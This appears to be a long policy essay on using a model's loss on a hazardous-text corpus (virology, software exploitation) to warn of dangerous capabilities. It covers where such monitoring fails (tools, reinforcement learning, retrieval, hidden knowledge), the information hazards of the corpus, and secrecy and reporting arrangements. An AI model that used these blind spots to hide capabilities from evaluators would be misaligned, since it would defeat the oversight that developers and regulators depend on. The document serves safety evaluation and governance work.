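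OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a few areas where models could cause severe harm, including biology and chemistry. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the framework relies on scalable tests, which a company can repeat with little labour, and the results go into reports used in deciding whether to approve a model. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper relies on safety buffers to cover the time between tests.

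A hazard loss rule would be most useful when a model improves faster in one field than it does in general. Suppose that a developer last evaluated a model at 9.3 units of compute on the invented curve, and a new run has reached 18.6. The reference curve gives an expected hazard loss of about 2.25, but the measured loss is 2.20. That loss matches a reference model trained with 35 units, nearly four times the compute of the last evaluated model. A rule based on general effective compute would not require another evaluation until 37 units. The hazard loss rule would require one now, at about half that compute.

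When progress is steady, the two approaches would give nearly the same date, and the older one needs no hazard corpus. The loss rule is also subject to the calibration error between models. A developer can treat a fall of 0.05 nats as a signal to test, but can't use it to predict the score.

### The warning about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI publicly warned that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached Critical cyber capability, the more severe of the two danger levels in its framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. The evaluations indicated significant advances in cybersecurity and in agentic coding (programming that a model carries out over many steps with software tools).

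OpenAI gave the warning before release, but after the model could do the work that concerned it. The company based the warning on tests of ability and human judgement, and did not cite loss as a reason. The case shows that evaluations can give the public some notice. To be useful, a loss signal would have to come well before those few days of testing.

A developer in OpenAI's position could measure the lead time afterwards if it had saved its checkpoints. It could compute each checkpoint's loss on a corpus about software exploitation, find the first checkpoint that would have set off the alarm, and compare its date with that of the first worrying evaluation. It would also have to evaluate some of the older checkpoints, because if nobody ran the test until August, the loss could seem to give an earlier warning than it did. A few such comparisons, including runs that turned out to be harmless,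 would give the first real measurements of lead time in a hazardous field.

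## Dangerous abilities that the loss can miss

Lead time can only be measured for abilities that show up in a base model's predictions. Some abilities don't, because the loss reflects only what a model learned in pretraining and uses when it continues a document. A model can later get knowledge from a search engine and skill from further training or tools, and its loss on the hazard corpus might stay high the whole time.

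### Knowledge supplied at run time

A developer measures the loss by giving the model a document and nothing else. When people use the model, they can paste in a research paper, or the model can run a search and read the results. This extra material can make up for what the model never learned.

Some of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on data without documents on dual-use biology (biology with both medical and weapons applications). The researchers had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert would know the answers to and a layperson would struggle with unless they could see the abstract, which would make them trivial. The filtered models did well when they could see the abstract.

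A measurement closer to the loss gave a different impression of the same models. For one of its knowledge tests, the paper computes the perplexity of each possible answer, corrected for length, without showing the model the other options. The filtered models did no better than guessing. From that result alone, a developer would have correctly concluded that the models had not learned the subject, but would have been wrong to conclude that they could not answer questions about it.

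The open-book result is less alarming than it may sound, because the questions were designed to be easy with the abstract available and so mainly tested reading. The paper also argues that anyone who can give a model a search tool could use the tool without the model, which limits how much the model adds. That argument is convincing for one question and one abstract, but weaker for a model that reads hundreds of papers and picks out relevant ones the user would not have recognised. The experiment did not cover that case.

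A developer could estimate how much a model gains from reading by measuring its loss on each document twice, once alone and once with a related document placed before it. Suppose a model gives a key term a probability of 0.001 without help and 0.5 after reading a paper that explains it. Its loss on that term falls from 6.9 nats to 0.7. The developer could run this comparison on harmless text, since skill at reading probably carries over between subjects. The comparison would not show when a model became dangerous, but a high loss on the hazard corpus should be less reassuring for a model that gains more from reading.

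A model's abilities also depend on which documents it can access. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. The model would then have the same loss for trusted users as for everyone else, but very different abilities.

### Tools and longer reasoning

The loss depends only on the model's parameters and the text. If a developer connects a model to a command line, the parameters stay the same, and so does the loss. The 20-fold increase in cybersecurity scores cited by Google DeepMind came from tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. Any part of that increase that did not involve changing the parameters could not have appeared in the loss.

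Software exploitation is the clearest example because a computer gives quick feedback. A cyber agent, a model that works on security tasks with software tools, can run a program, read the error message and try something else. It can learn some of what it needs from the program, so it does not need to have memorised a description of the flaw.

Repeated attempts can also turn a weak ability into a strong one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and software can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

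chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 18% after 10 attempts, 64% after 50 and 98% after 200. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the chance would rise more slowly. But a developer could still raise it substantially by running more attempts, and the loss would not change. In virology, an attempt can take days of laboratory work, so a model cannot make up for a low success rate as easily.

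Longer reasoning has a similar effect. Suppose a technical report says that a file has 36 blocks of 512 bytes and later gives its size as 18,432 bytes. A hazard corpus consists of finished documents, so when a developer measures the loss, the model has to predict each token without first writing out any reasoning. It might give the correct digits of the file size a combined probability of 0.05, a surprise of 3.0 nats. If it could write out the multiplication first, it might give them a probability of 0.95, a surprise of 0.05 nats.

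### Training after pretraining

Reinforcement learning can teach a model skills that few documents describe. For example, a developer can train a model on thousands of automatically graded programming tasks. This training doesn't reward the model for predicting security reports, so its loss on them could rise, fall or stay the same while it becomes much better at finding security flaws.

It would also stop being comparable with the base model's loss. Text on the internet expresses the same idea in many ways, and a base model spreads its probability among them. Later training teaches a model to prefer some ways of writing. Suppose that a sentence has four equally common continuations with the same meaning:

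- The base model gives each a probability of 0.25, so its average surprise is 1.39 nats.
- The tuned model gives its preferred wording 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, so its average surprise is 3.46 nats.

Both models know the same fact, but the tuned model's loss on this token is 2.07 nats higher. If the same gap occurs at 5% of the tokens in the corpus, the average loss rises by about 0.10 nats. On the invented reference curve from earlier, a rise in loss from 2.30 to 2.40 lowers effective compute from 9.3 units to 2.9. The tuned model would seem to have lost more than two-thirds of its progress in the field, even if it had become more useful to an attacker.

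A developer could build a separate reference curve from models that had all gone through the same tuning, but tuning methods change between generations of models, so the curve would soon be out of date. Correcting the score of each token in the vocabulary, as Shilov and colleagues did, would fix a general preference for some words but not a preference that depends on the sentence. The loss series therefore has to end with pretraining, even for a developer who doesn't intend to manipulate the numbers.

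A base model's loss may still help predict what later training could achieve. A model that knows little virology would probably need to acquire that knowledge before reinforcement learning could make it useful in the field. In software, the reinforcement learning tasks can teach much of the skill, so a high loss on exploitation text is less reassuring than a high loss on virology text. This is a judgement, and testing it would require comparing many base models with their tuned versions in both fields.

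### Genome models and the Evo 2 check

The closest existing practice to a hazard corpus comes from genome language models. These models predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a text model predicts the next token. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4, or 2 bits per letter. Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, was trained on more than 9.3 trillion letters of genetic sequence. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), its developers excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data.

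The developers then used perplexity to check the effect. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports that Evo 2 had a higher perplexity on viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms such as animals and plants, than on viruses that infect bacteria and other simple cells. The first set corresponds to a hazard corpus and the second to a control corpus. The developers used them to confirm that the model lacked an ability, whereas an early warning would use them to detect a new one.

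The exclusion seemed to work on this test. Black and colleagues measured a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 12 genomes of human-infecting viruses and found a median perplexity of 3.83, barely better than guessing. They had shortened the model's context, which may have made its predictions worse. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing biological AI, says that excluding the viruses weakened Evo 2's practical predictions about human viruses as well as its modelling of their sequences.

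### Knowledge the predictions do not express

A model can hold information in its internal activity without using it to predict the next letter. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared the information in Evo 2's internal activity with the information in its predictions, using a set of tests called BioRiskEval. One test used laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins in human viruses. The researchers ranked the mutations by the probability Evo 2 gave to each altered sequence. The average correlation between this ranking and the measurements was 0.034, so the model's output contained almost no information about the mutations' effects.

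They then used a small set of labelled examples to fit a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a measurement from a model's internal activity. On a separate set of mutations, the probe's correlation was 0.151 or 0.159, depending on how they chose the layer of the network. A protein model whose developers had not excluded viruses scored about the same. The output probabilities still did poorly on this second set, so the probe's better result was not due to easier examples.

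Some of the probe's success came from what it learned from its labelled examples. The researchers also fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1, a text model that had not trained on genetic sequences, and Evo 2's result was 52.8% better than Llama's. That implies a correlation of about 0.10 for Llama, roughly two-thirds of Evo 2's. The remaining third is better evidence that Evo 2 had learned something relevant despite the filter.

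The result for virulence was stronger. A probe of Evo 2's internal activity predicted how deadly influenza A strains were to mice with a correlation of up to 0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between strains and was 77% better than the best result with Llama. When the researchers trained Evo 2 further on influenza sequences, its perplexity fell sharply, but the best correlation improved by only 5%. They concluded that perplexity may not be a good proxy for what the model represents about virulence.

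These are small effects in one model, and the virulence data covered a single type of virus. Wei and colleagues call the mutation correlations modest and say that their findings do not directly show a real-world threat. Even so, a developer who looked only at perplexity would have concluded, slightly wrongly, that Evo 2 had learned almost nothing about the effects of mutations in human viruses. Further training can also restore some of the withheld ability in genome models, so a high loss in the developer's version does not show what the model could do after someone else trains it further.

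A filter can also miss indirect sources of knowledge. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 genome models on tasks involving viruses. One model that had trained on no viral sequences scored 69.9 out of 100 at classifying viruses from unfamiliar genera, against 75.9 for the best model, which had trained on many viruses. The paper suggests that the first model learned from fragments of viruses embedded in the genomes of their hosts. However, a small network without pretraining scored 66.1, so most of the first model's score probably came from the labelled examples used to train the classifiers. *ViroBench* did not measure the first model's next-letter loss.

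Black and colleagues have a more basic objection to perplexity. Most legitimate users need a reliable model, but someone trying to cause harm can tolerate many failures. They argue that a model with very high perplexity and a small chance of producing something viable and unfamiliar could be more worrying than one with lower perplexity that never departs from its training data. The loss averages over known examples, so it would rank these two models in the wrong order.

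For text models, the nearest equivalent is a model that has undergone unlearning but regains the knowledge after a short fine-tuning run. It is less clear how often ordinary text models hide knowledge this way during pretraining. A developer could check by fitting probes at each checkpoint, but this requires labelled examples from the hazardous field.

### A low loss without practical ability

The opposite error occurs when a model predicts specialist text well but cannot do the work. *ViroBench* includes an example from genetics, in which models had to complete a viral gene from its beginning. The researchers used AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein shapes, to compare the resulting proteins with the natural versions. Only 22 of 1,143 generated proteins had broadly the same fold as their natural counterparts. The best matches were mostly short proteins and proteins from viruses that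 infect bacteria.

Ye and colleagues describe a mismatch between how well models predict sequences and whether the sequences they generate would function, and they call it a latent biosecurity risk. A model that predicts well but generates poorly would set off a false alarm. The example is also weaker than it seems, because the best models in the main comparison averaged 1.87 to 1.90 bits per letter on viral genomes, where guessing gives 2, so none of them predicted the sequences very well. Evo 2's largest version was among the best on both prediction and the statistical realism of its generated genes, which suggests that the two are related.

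A low loss on virology papers may partly reflect familiarity with their style. Even a model that knows their content may lack practical skills, such as noticing that a culture looks wrong and knowing what to try next. Published papers rarely describe these skills in detail. Troubleshooting notes would cover them more directly, but would also be more sensitive.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 finished commercial models on hazardous chemical and biological knowledge, on whether they kept refusing harmful requests under pressure, and on how usable their answers were when they complied. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Over 41 months, knowledge rose in every family of models, but resistance to harmful requests did not improve in every family. The researchers say that knowledge alone overstates risk, because a model may know hazardous facts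 and still refuse to share them.

For an early warning, the usability of a model's answers matters more than whether it refuses, because a base model has not yet learned to refuse and the warning is meant to show what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Jin and colleagues found that models that refused more reliably did not give less usable answers when they complied. But nobody tried to carry out the instructions. The researchers judged the written answers, mostly with another language model, which scored them 18 points higher on a 100-point scale than human experts did.

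An uplift trial would test this directly, but it can miss a real effect when few people succeed. Suppose that 5 of 100 volunteers complete a procedure without a model and 10 of 100 complete it with one. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but the standard error of the difference is 3.7 percentage points, so the 5-point gap could easily be chance.

### Whether an alarm only needs to trigger tests

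Supporters of a loss signal could reply that it only needs to help the developer decide when to run a proper evaluation, even if it doesn't measure danger itself. This is a good answer when a model has low loss but no practical ability, because the evaluation shows that the model cannot do the work and the developer has lost only some time and money.

A loss signal is much less useful when the loss stays high, because no alarm prompts a test. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of training runs produce a dangerous new ability, that the signal detects 60% of them, and that it gives a false alarm in 10% of the other runs. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 24%, which easily justifies an evaluation. Without an alarm, the chance falls from 5% to about 2.3%. That is still too high to skip an evaluation for abilities that could cause mass harm, so developers should use the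 signal only to add tests, never to cancel scheduled ones.

How much tests triggered by general progress help depends on why the loss missed the ability. They would catch some of the danger from knowledge supplied at run time, since reading skill improves along with other abilities. The developer should also repeat its evaluation before giving a model a new search tool or database, with the model able to use it during the test. *Deep Ignorance* found that circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen topics, stopped models from answering even with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The developer would need an evaluation to tell whether such a safeguard worked, because the base model's loss would not show it.

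Loss on hazardous text mostly fails to warn of abilities gained through tools and reinforcement learning, because these come after the useful part of the loss series is over. Developers need other triggers for testing, such as the end of each round of reinforcement learning, a large increase in the computing time a model may spend on an answer, or access to new software. Anthropic's rule of testing after six months of accumulated improvements partly meets this need, although a cyber agent could improve considerably in less time. A hazard corpus is therefore likely to be more useful for virology than for software exploitation.

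Hidden knowledge is harder to deal with. A developer could fit probes at the checkpoints where it already measures the loss, and run an evaluation if the loss or the probe results change unexpectedly. But probes would catch only the kinds of knowledge that somebody had thought to label. Black and colleagues call for "rule-out" evaluations, tests sensitive enough to show with confidence that a particular harm is absent or acceptably unlikely. Their proposal is at an early stage, and they say it needs more research.

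An alarm's usefulness also depends on the evaluation it triggers. *Deep Ignorance* reports that on WMDP-Bio, a widely used multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its filtered version of the test excludes questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. If a developer used the original test to check an alarm, a model that had learned only to pick the longest answer would seem to confirm it.

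## Information hazards of assembling the reference corpus

Even if the loss signal is used only to trigger extra tests, the developer has to build a corpus of hazardous text, store it and decide who may see it. The corpus creates an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Three of Bostrom's categories, as summarized in the forum post *Types of information hazards*, apply here. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint; an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details; and an attention hazard comes from drawing notice to something potent, even if people already know about it.

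### Why a collection can be worse than its parts

Suppose an expert builds a corpus of 100 published papers by screening 20,000 candidates at ten minutes each. The screening takes about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Anyone who steals the list of titles skips that work, even though every paper on it was already public.

The thief also learns which of the 20,000 papers the expert considers important and which results the expert considers reliable. A person without training in the field cannot easily judge either. If the developer has marked the important passages, as a weighted loss requires, the thief also knows what to read first.

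A small experiment suggests that people get much better information about a threat from a model when they already know what to look for. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, used a biological threat that a group of scientists had studied but not yet published. Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to predict its consequences. Ten used an Anthropic model and web search and averaged 28 out of 100. Two used web search alone and averaged 43, while an old magazine article on a related subject scored 36. Esvelt, who had helped write the unpublished report, then questioned the same model while trying not to give anything away, and the model's summary scored 80. The participants had mostly accepted the model's early mistakes. Esvelt asked it to give examples and reconsider its answers whether or not they were right,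 and he believes he scored higher partly because he could avoid irrelevant tangents. The study covered one threat and very few people, and Esvelt cannot rule out that his questions contained hints.

A thief could also use the corpus to fine-tune a model, but this seems a smaller danger. The 100 papers contain about 750,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of what the filtered Wikipedia models needed to relearn biology. The thief could more easily let a model read the papers at run time, as in the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*.

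### How secrecy law treats compilations

The main US order on state secrets, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items. Under section 1.7(e), the items together must reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the ordinary standards for secrecy and that the individual items do not already reveal. When an earlier order with the same wording was in force, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations.

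The order applies only to information that the US government owns, commissions or controls. It therefore doesn't cover a company that collects journal articles for its own use, but it may cover one that builds a corpus for a government agency.

The rules for nuclear information go further. Under section 1045.130 of the US federal regulations in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), a large number of similar unclassified items may merit classification because of their "selection, arrangement, or completeness". A good hazard corpus would have all three qualities. Section 1045.90 also lets the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, but no other official, classify information that private parties produced without a government contract. A company's collection of public papers on nuclear weapons could therefore, in principle, be classified. Neither text gives officials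 the same power over private collections on virology or software exploitation.

Specialists disagree about whether such rules make sense. FAS's *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article, argues that a compilation should stay unclassified if the compiler has added nothing of substance. An adversary could collect the same items, so secrecy would cost money without protecting anything. Pointless secrecy also makes people take the rest of the classification system less seriously. If a set of items does reveal a secret, officials should have classified at least one of them.

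The chapter treats a compilation differently if it required expert judgement, as when a specialist selects the reliable data for a technical handbook. According to the chapter, effort alone does not justify secrecy, though officials on the Manhattan Project used 15 person-years as a guideline for substantial effort. The screening in the example above took less than two person-years, so the value of the stolen list would come mainly from the expert's judgement.

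Even the order of a list can be sensitive. In a 1978 case described in the chapter, a court let the National Security Council withhold a list of its policy studies, including the unclassified titles, because their dates and sequence could show foreign analysts what worried the government and when. The court did not rule out a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. Similarly, a hazard corpus ranked by danger would be more sensitive than the same documents in random order.

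Nobody has a good way to tell when a partial collection becomes sensitive. The chapter discusses a hypothetical rule under which the location of one missile silo is public and the locations of all 500 are secret, which leaves it unclear how to treat a list of 23, or of 499. A developer who released a few documents at a time to show outsiders what its corpus contained would face the same problem.

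### What could leak, and to whom

The most obvious risk is that the documents leak, and the danger depends on what they contain. Textbook chapters would add little to what a library offers, but unpublished laboratory notes could give an attacker new information. The people who could leak the documents include the developer's staff, contractors who label the passages, and anyone who breaks into the storage. Measuring the loss does not change the model's parameters, so the model retains nothing. However, software often records its inputs, and copies of the documents could end up in logs and backups.

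The selection criteria are an idea hazard because a detailed list of topics, even without instructions, shows what specialists fear most. General categories are much safer to publish. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, publicly describes a narrow set of catastrophic topics that developers should exclude from training data. Its proposed access policy would let biosecurity specialists use the narrow set, after extra vetting, to evaluate what a model can still do with its safeguards in place. A hazard corpus would have a similar purpose and could follow the same policy.

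The classifier that found the documents may be more dangerous than the list of them, because it can rank any number of other documents, including ones the developer has never seen. It may also hold parts of the text it learned from. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered long stretches of a genome model's training data from its output alone. Developers who filter their training data already have such classifiers and the documents they removed, so a hazard corpus adds less new risk for them than for a developer starting from nothing.

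The developer also needs a way to recognise the documents and keep them out of its training data. The Bloom filter that Magnusson and colleagues used contains no readable text, but anyone with a copy can check every published paper against it. For a corpus of public papers, sharing the filter would be almost as bad as sharing the titles.

Scores for individual documents can also identify them. Suppose a model is public and its developer publishes the loss on each of 400 documents without their titles. An outsider can compute the model's loss on 20,000 candidate papers and look for matches. If the losses are spread evenly over a range of 1 nat, a score with three decimal places matches about 20 candidates by chance. A score with six decimal places matches only about 0.02, so almost any match would be correct. This works only if the outsider closely copies the developer's text cleaning. Scores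 from several checkpoints would also show which documents the model has not yet learned, and therefore which could add most to what it already provides.

### Why a single average reveals least

An average over the whole corpus hides the individual documents, provided that the developer does not publish two averages that differ by one document. This could easily happen when the developer finds that a document was in the training data, drops it and recomputes the loss. With 400 documents,

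loss on the dropped document = 400 × (old average) − 399 × (new average)

If the developer rounds both averages to four decimal places, an outsider can recover the loss on the dropped document to within 0.04 nats. With two decimal places, the error can be as large as 4 nats, which makes the outsider's estimate useless. Rounding to two places typically changes the average by only about 0.003 nats, far less than the 0.047-nat alarm margin in the earlier example.

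An outsider who can submit models for measurement could also test whether a suspected paper is in the corpus by training a model on it and seeing whether the average loss falls. If the model memorises one of 400 documents and its loss on that document drops by 2 nats, the average falls by 0.005 nats, which rounding would often hide. Training on many suspected papers at once would produce a visible fall, so whoever holds the corpus should limit the number of submissions.

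Average losses for separate topics reveal more than the overall average. In a topic with only five documents, each one makes up a fifth of the average, and the topic names disclose part of the selection criteria. The overall average also carries some risk, since an attacker could use a low value to choose which model to steal.

| Output | What an outsider could learn | Who could reasonably see it |
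|---|---|---|
| Documents, titles or Bloom filter | The material itself, or a reading list | Only the people who maintain the corpus |
| Detailed criteria or classifier | What specialists fear and how to find more of it | The same people and vetted evaluators |
| Loss on each document | Possibly which papers are in the corpus and which the model has not learned | The same people and vetted evaluators |
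| Average for each topic | The topics and where the model is improving | Evaluators and government bodies under a confidentiality agreement |
| One rounded average | Roughly how well the model predicts the whole field | Possibly the public |

### Measuring with less dangerous text

The simplest way to reduce the risk is to use text one step away from the hazard, as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) does. Its creators wrote questions about knowledge that is related to weapons work or needed for it, removed those they considered too sensitive, and published the rest in 2024. *Deep Ignorance* found the biology questions easy to game. WMDP's creators also assembled collections of text for unlearning experiments. Anyone can download the harmless biology text, but researchers have to apply for the papers closer to the hazard, even though those papers came from the open literature.

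Proxy text makes the warning less sensitive. Suppose that when a model makes hazard-specific progress, its loss on the proxy falls only 40% as much as its loss on hazardous text. With an alarm margin of 0.047 nats, the hazard loss would have to fall about 0.12 nats below its expected value to trigger the proxy alarm. If the expected hazard loss is 2.30, by then the model would match a reference model with about 46 units of compute on the invented curve. Measuring the hazard loss directly would trigger the alarm at 17 units. The 40% is also invented, and a developer could measure the real figure only by comparing the proxy with a hazard corpus.

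Experts could also write new passages. These would be absent from the training data, and nobody could match them to public papers. But each passage would put an expert's knowledge into a new document, so a leak might do more harm. Experts could write only a limited amount, and the loss might partly reflect the style of a few writers.

Model-generated text is cheaper but would break the rule against machine-written text that Xuyang and colleagues set for their code corpus. It is better suited to testing a classifier, as Anthropic did with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA supplied a list of indicators that distinguish worrying nuclear questions from ordinary ones. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, tested it on artificial prompts, and in August 2025 reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.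 The case shows that a specialist agency can share general criteria without handing over secret documents, but measuring loss requires the text itself.

The owner of any reference corpus can add decoys to detect theft. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, suggest planting realistic records with subtle biological impossibilities, so that an attempt to use one signals possible misuse. Decoys would not affect the loss if the developer left them out of the average. Watermarks, which are hidden identifiers for tracing a leaked copy, are harder to accommodate, because copies with slightly different wording give slightly different losses. Everyone who measures the loss should therefore compute it on identical text.

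### Keeping the corpus in other hands

A government agency or specialist body could hold the corpus and measure the loss itself, so that the developer never sees the documents. The White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026, gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. A classified corpus could fit into such a process.

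A government body that ran the measurement itself could use exactly the right text, but it would probably measure less often. If the alarm rule requires two consecutive low readings, a developer who measures every five days would get the second reading five days after the first, while a government body that received one checkpoint a month would have to wait a month. The government body would also have to search the developer's training data for copies of the documents, because the developer would not know what to remove.

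An outside institute that holds the corpus also needs the developer's cooperation. Citing people who spoke to the Financial Times, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Without that access, the institute could not have measured the model's loss before release, even with an excellent hazard corpus. Esvelt recommends inviting biologists with private knowledge of threats to test models in settings that a trusted third party has certified as secure, but he expects it to be hard to recruit experts for every new model. Measuring loss has an advantage here because the experts need to choose the text only once.

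A secure enclave could let the corpus holder and the developer measure the loss without revealing the documents or the model to each other. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the computer's operator should be unable to read, and the hardware can prove which program is running inside it. The corpus holder sends encrypted documents, the developer sends an encrypted model, and a program that both have inspected computes the loss and releases only the average.

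OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot of this arrangement with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The pilot used enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips to evaluate a model on CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions that the institute hosted. Anthropic supplied an open-source model instead of one of its own. The pilot tested feasibility on a small scale, which is much easier than protecting a frontier model spread over many chips. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

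In principle, the loss measured inside an enclave is the same as the loss measured outside it, but nobody can freely investigate a strange result. After a sudden fall in loss, the developer cannot read the documents that improved most to see whether the model has memorised them. The two sides would have to agree in advance on any other outputs, such as the median loss as well as the average. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that enclaves need special hardware, cost more and are complex to set up, and that using them to hide data durably during research is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. Measuring loss should be easier than open-ended research, since the program is fixed and returns only one or two numbers.

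### Grading biological data by risk

The proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues aims more broadly to control new data about dangerous pathogens before AI developers can train on it. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL) according to the abilities a model might gain from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is most of biology | None, or optional monitoring |
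| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a log of users |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread and escape detection | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening in advance |

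The top two levels would also require trusted research environments, where approved researchers can run programs on the data but cannot take the data away. The operators check every result before it leaves. Health researchers in England already use such a system, called OpenSAFELY. A second article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), brought the debate to the journal *Science*. More than 100 researchers have endorsed data controls in general, but not necessarily each of the five levels.

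Most hazard corpora would fall outside these rules, because the proposal covers newly created biological data and a typical corpus would consist of existing articles. The rules would apply more directly to genome models. If Evo 2's developers repeated their perplexity check on newly sequenced viruses from the excluded group, those sequences would be at least BDL-1, and the developers would need managed access to them.

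A corpus containing unpublished results from BDL-3 or BDL-4 research would logically need the same protection as the results. The developer would have to bring its model into the research environment, and the operators could release the average loss, because the proposal allows aggregate measures to leave. Bloomfield and colleagues expect these environments to be expensive because of the computing power needed to train models, and they want Congress to pay for a shared platform. Measuring loss would be one of the platform's easier tasks.

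Delays could be a bigger problem. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to consider requests for genetic data, and a 100-day training run could finish before they decide. Bloomfield and colleagues call for guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to a neutral body. A developer would also need permission for the whole run in advance, because applying separately for each checkpoint would make the warnings come too late.

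The proposal also shows why selection criteria cannot be entirely secret. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to publish objective rules specifying the virus families, kinds of data and quantities at each level, because vague rules have led to inconsistent decisions. These rules would reveal which data the board considers dangerous. A developer could similarly publish the general categories of its corpus but keep the list of documents secret.

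Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels rest on an untested assumption that data on a trait gives a model abilities related to that trait. But some models can predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses survive and reproduce. If this works widely, restrictions on the top levels would achieve less. The researchers call for experiments that train models with and without particular datasets, and measuring loss could be an easy first step in these experiments.

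Critics have also asked whether the proposal would slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies it to the early weeks of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Some documents in a hazard corpus might then become public, and its holder would have to replace them and recalibrate the loss.

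### When the text is already public

Most papers in a virology corpus would already be available to the public through libraries, so keeping the corpus secret might protect little. The nuclear rules address this concern by requiring officials to consider whether information is already so widely known that classifying it would make the classification system less credible. Secrecy would also prevent outside researchers from finding mistakes in the corpus.

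A public document can become more dangerous when an expert vouches for it, because readers then know to trust it. Under section 1045.65 of the nuclear rules, people with access to secrets must not comment on suspected secrets in the open literature, even to confirm that they are accurate. A hazard corpus selected by specialists would be a list of such confirmations. Esvelt's experiment also suggests that guidance on what to pursue can help a good deal even when everyone has access to a capable model.

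The hazard is much smaller for a corpus that anyone could reproduce. An attacker would learn nothing about which articles matter from a collection of every article a general virology journal published in one year. AI search tools may also make relevant papers easier to find, which would reduce the value of a stolen reading list, though not necessarily the value of an expert's opinion.

A developer should start with a corpus chosen by a simple public rule and check how well the model's loss on it predicts scores on a hazardous-knowledge test. Experts should select documents by how dangerous they are only if the simple corpus works noticeably worse. Unpublished material should stay with a specialist body or out of the corpus altogether. The developer can always add more sensitive documents later, but nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity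 blind spot* points out.

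## Reporting the numbers to regulators

A developer could report its loss on a hazard corpus to a government without sharing the documents. No published standard prescribes a format for such a report, but it should generally describe the measurement choices that shift the loss by a few hundredths of a nat.

### What a report would contain

A loss of 2.19 nats means little to a regulator who doesn't know which text the developer used, how much context the model had, or what loss to expect at that stage of the run. The developer should fix the corpus version, units, context length, averaging rule, reference curve and checkpoint schedule for the whole run before training starts. The report would then add an entry for each checkpoint.

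Each entry should include a hash of the checkpoint. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If the developer sends the hash on the day it saves the checkpoint, the regulator can detect a later switch to a different model.

The table shows one invented entry. It uses the earlier invented reference curve, on which the last fully evaluated model had a hazard loss of 2.30.

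| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Virology, version 3, 400 documents; control corpus of general biology, version 3, 400 documents |
| Units | Nats per token, averaged over documents; 4 characters per token |
| Context length | Window of 2,000 tokens, moving 500 at a time |
| Checkpoint | Number 12 of 20, day 60 of 100, with its hash |
| Hazard loss | 2.19 (standard error 0.02) |
| Change in hazard loss since checkpoint 11 | −0.04 (standard error 0.003) |
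| Expected hazard loss | 2.25, with an alarm margin of 0.047 |
| Control loss | 2.13 (standard error 0.02), against an expected 2.14 |
| Effective compute on virology | 41 units (31 to 55), against 9.3 for the last evaluated model |
| Contamination check | No copies in the training data since checkpoint 11 |
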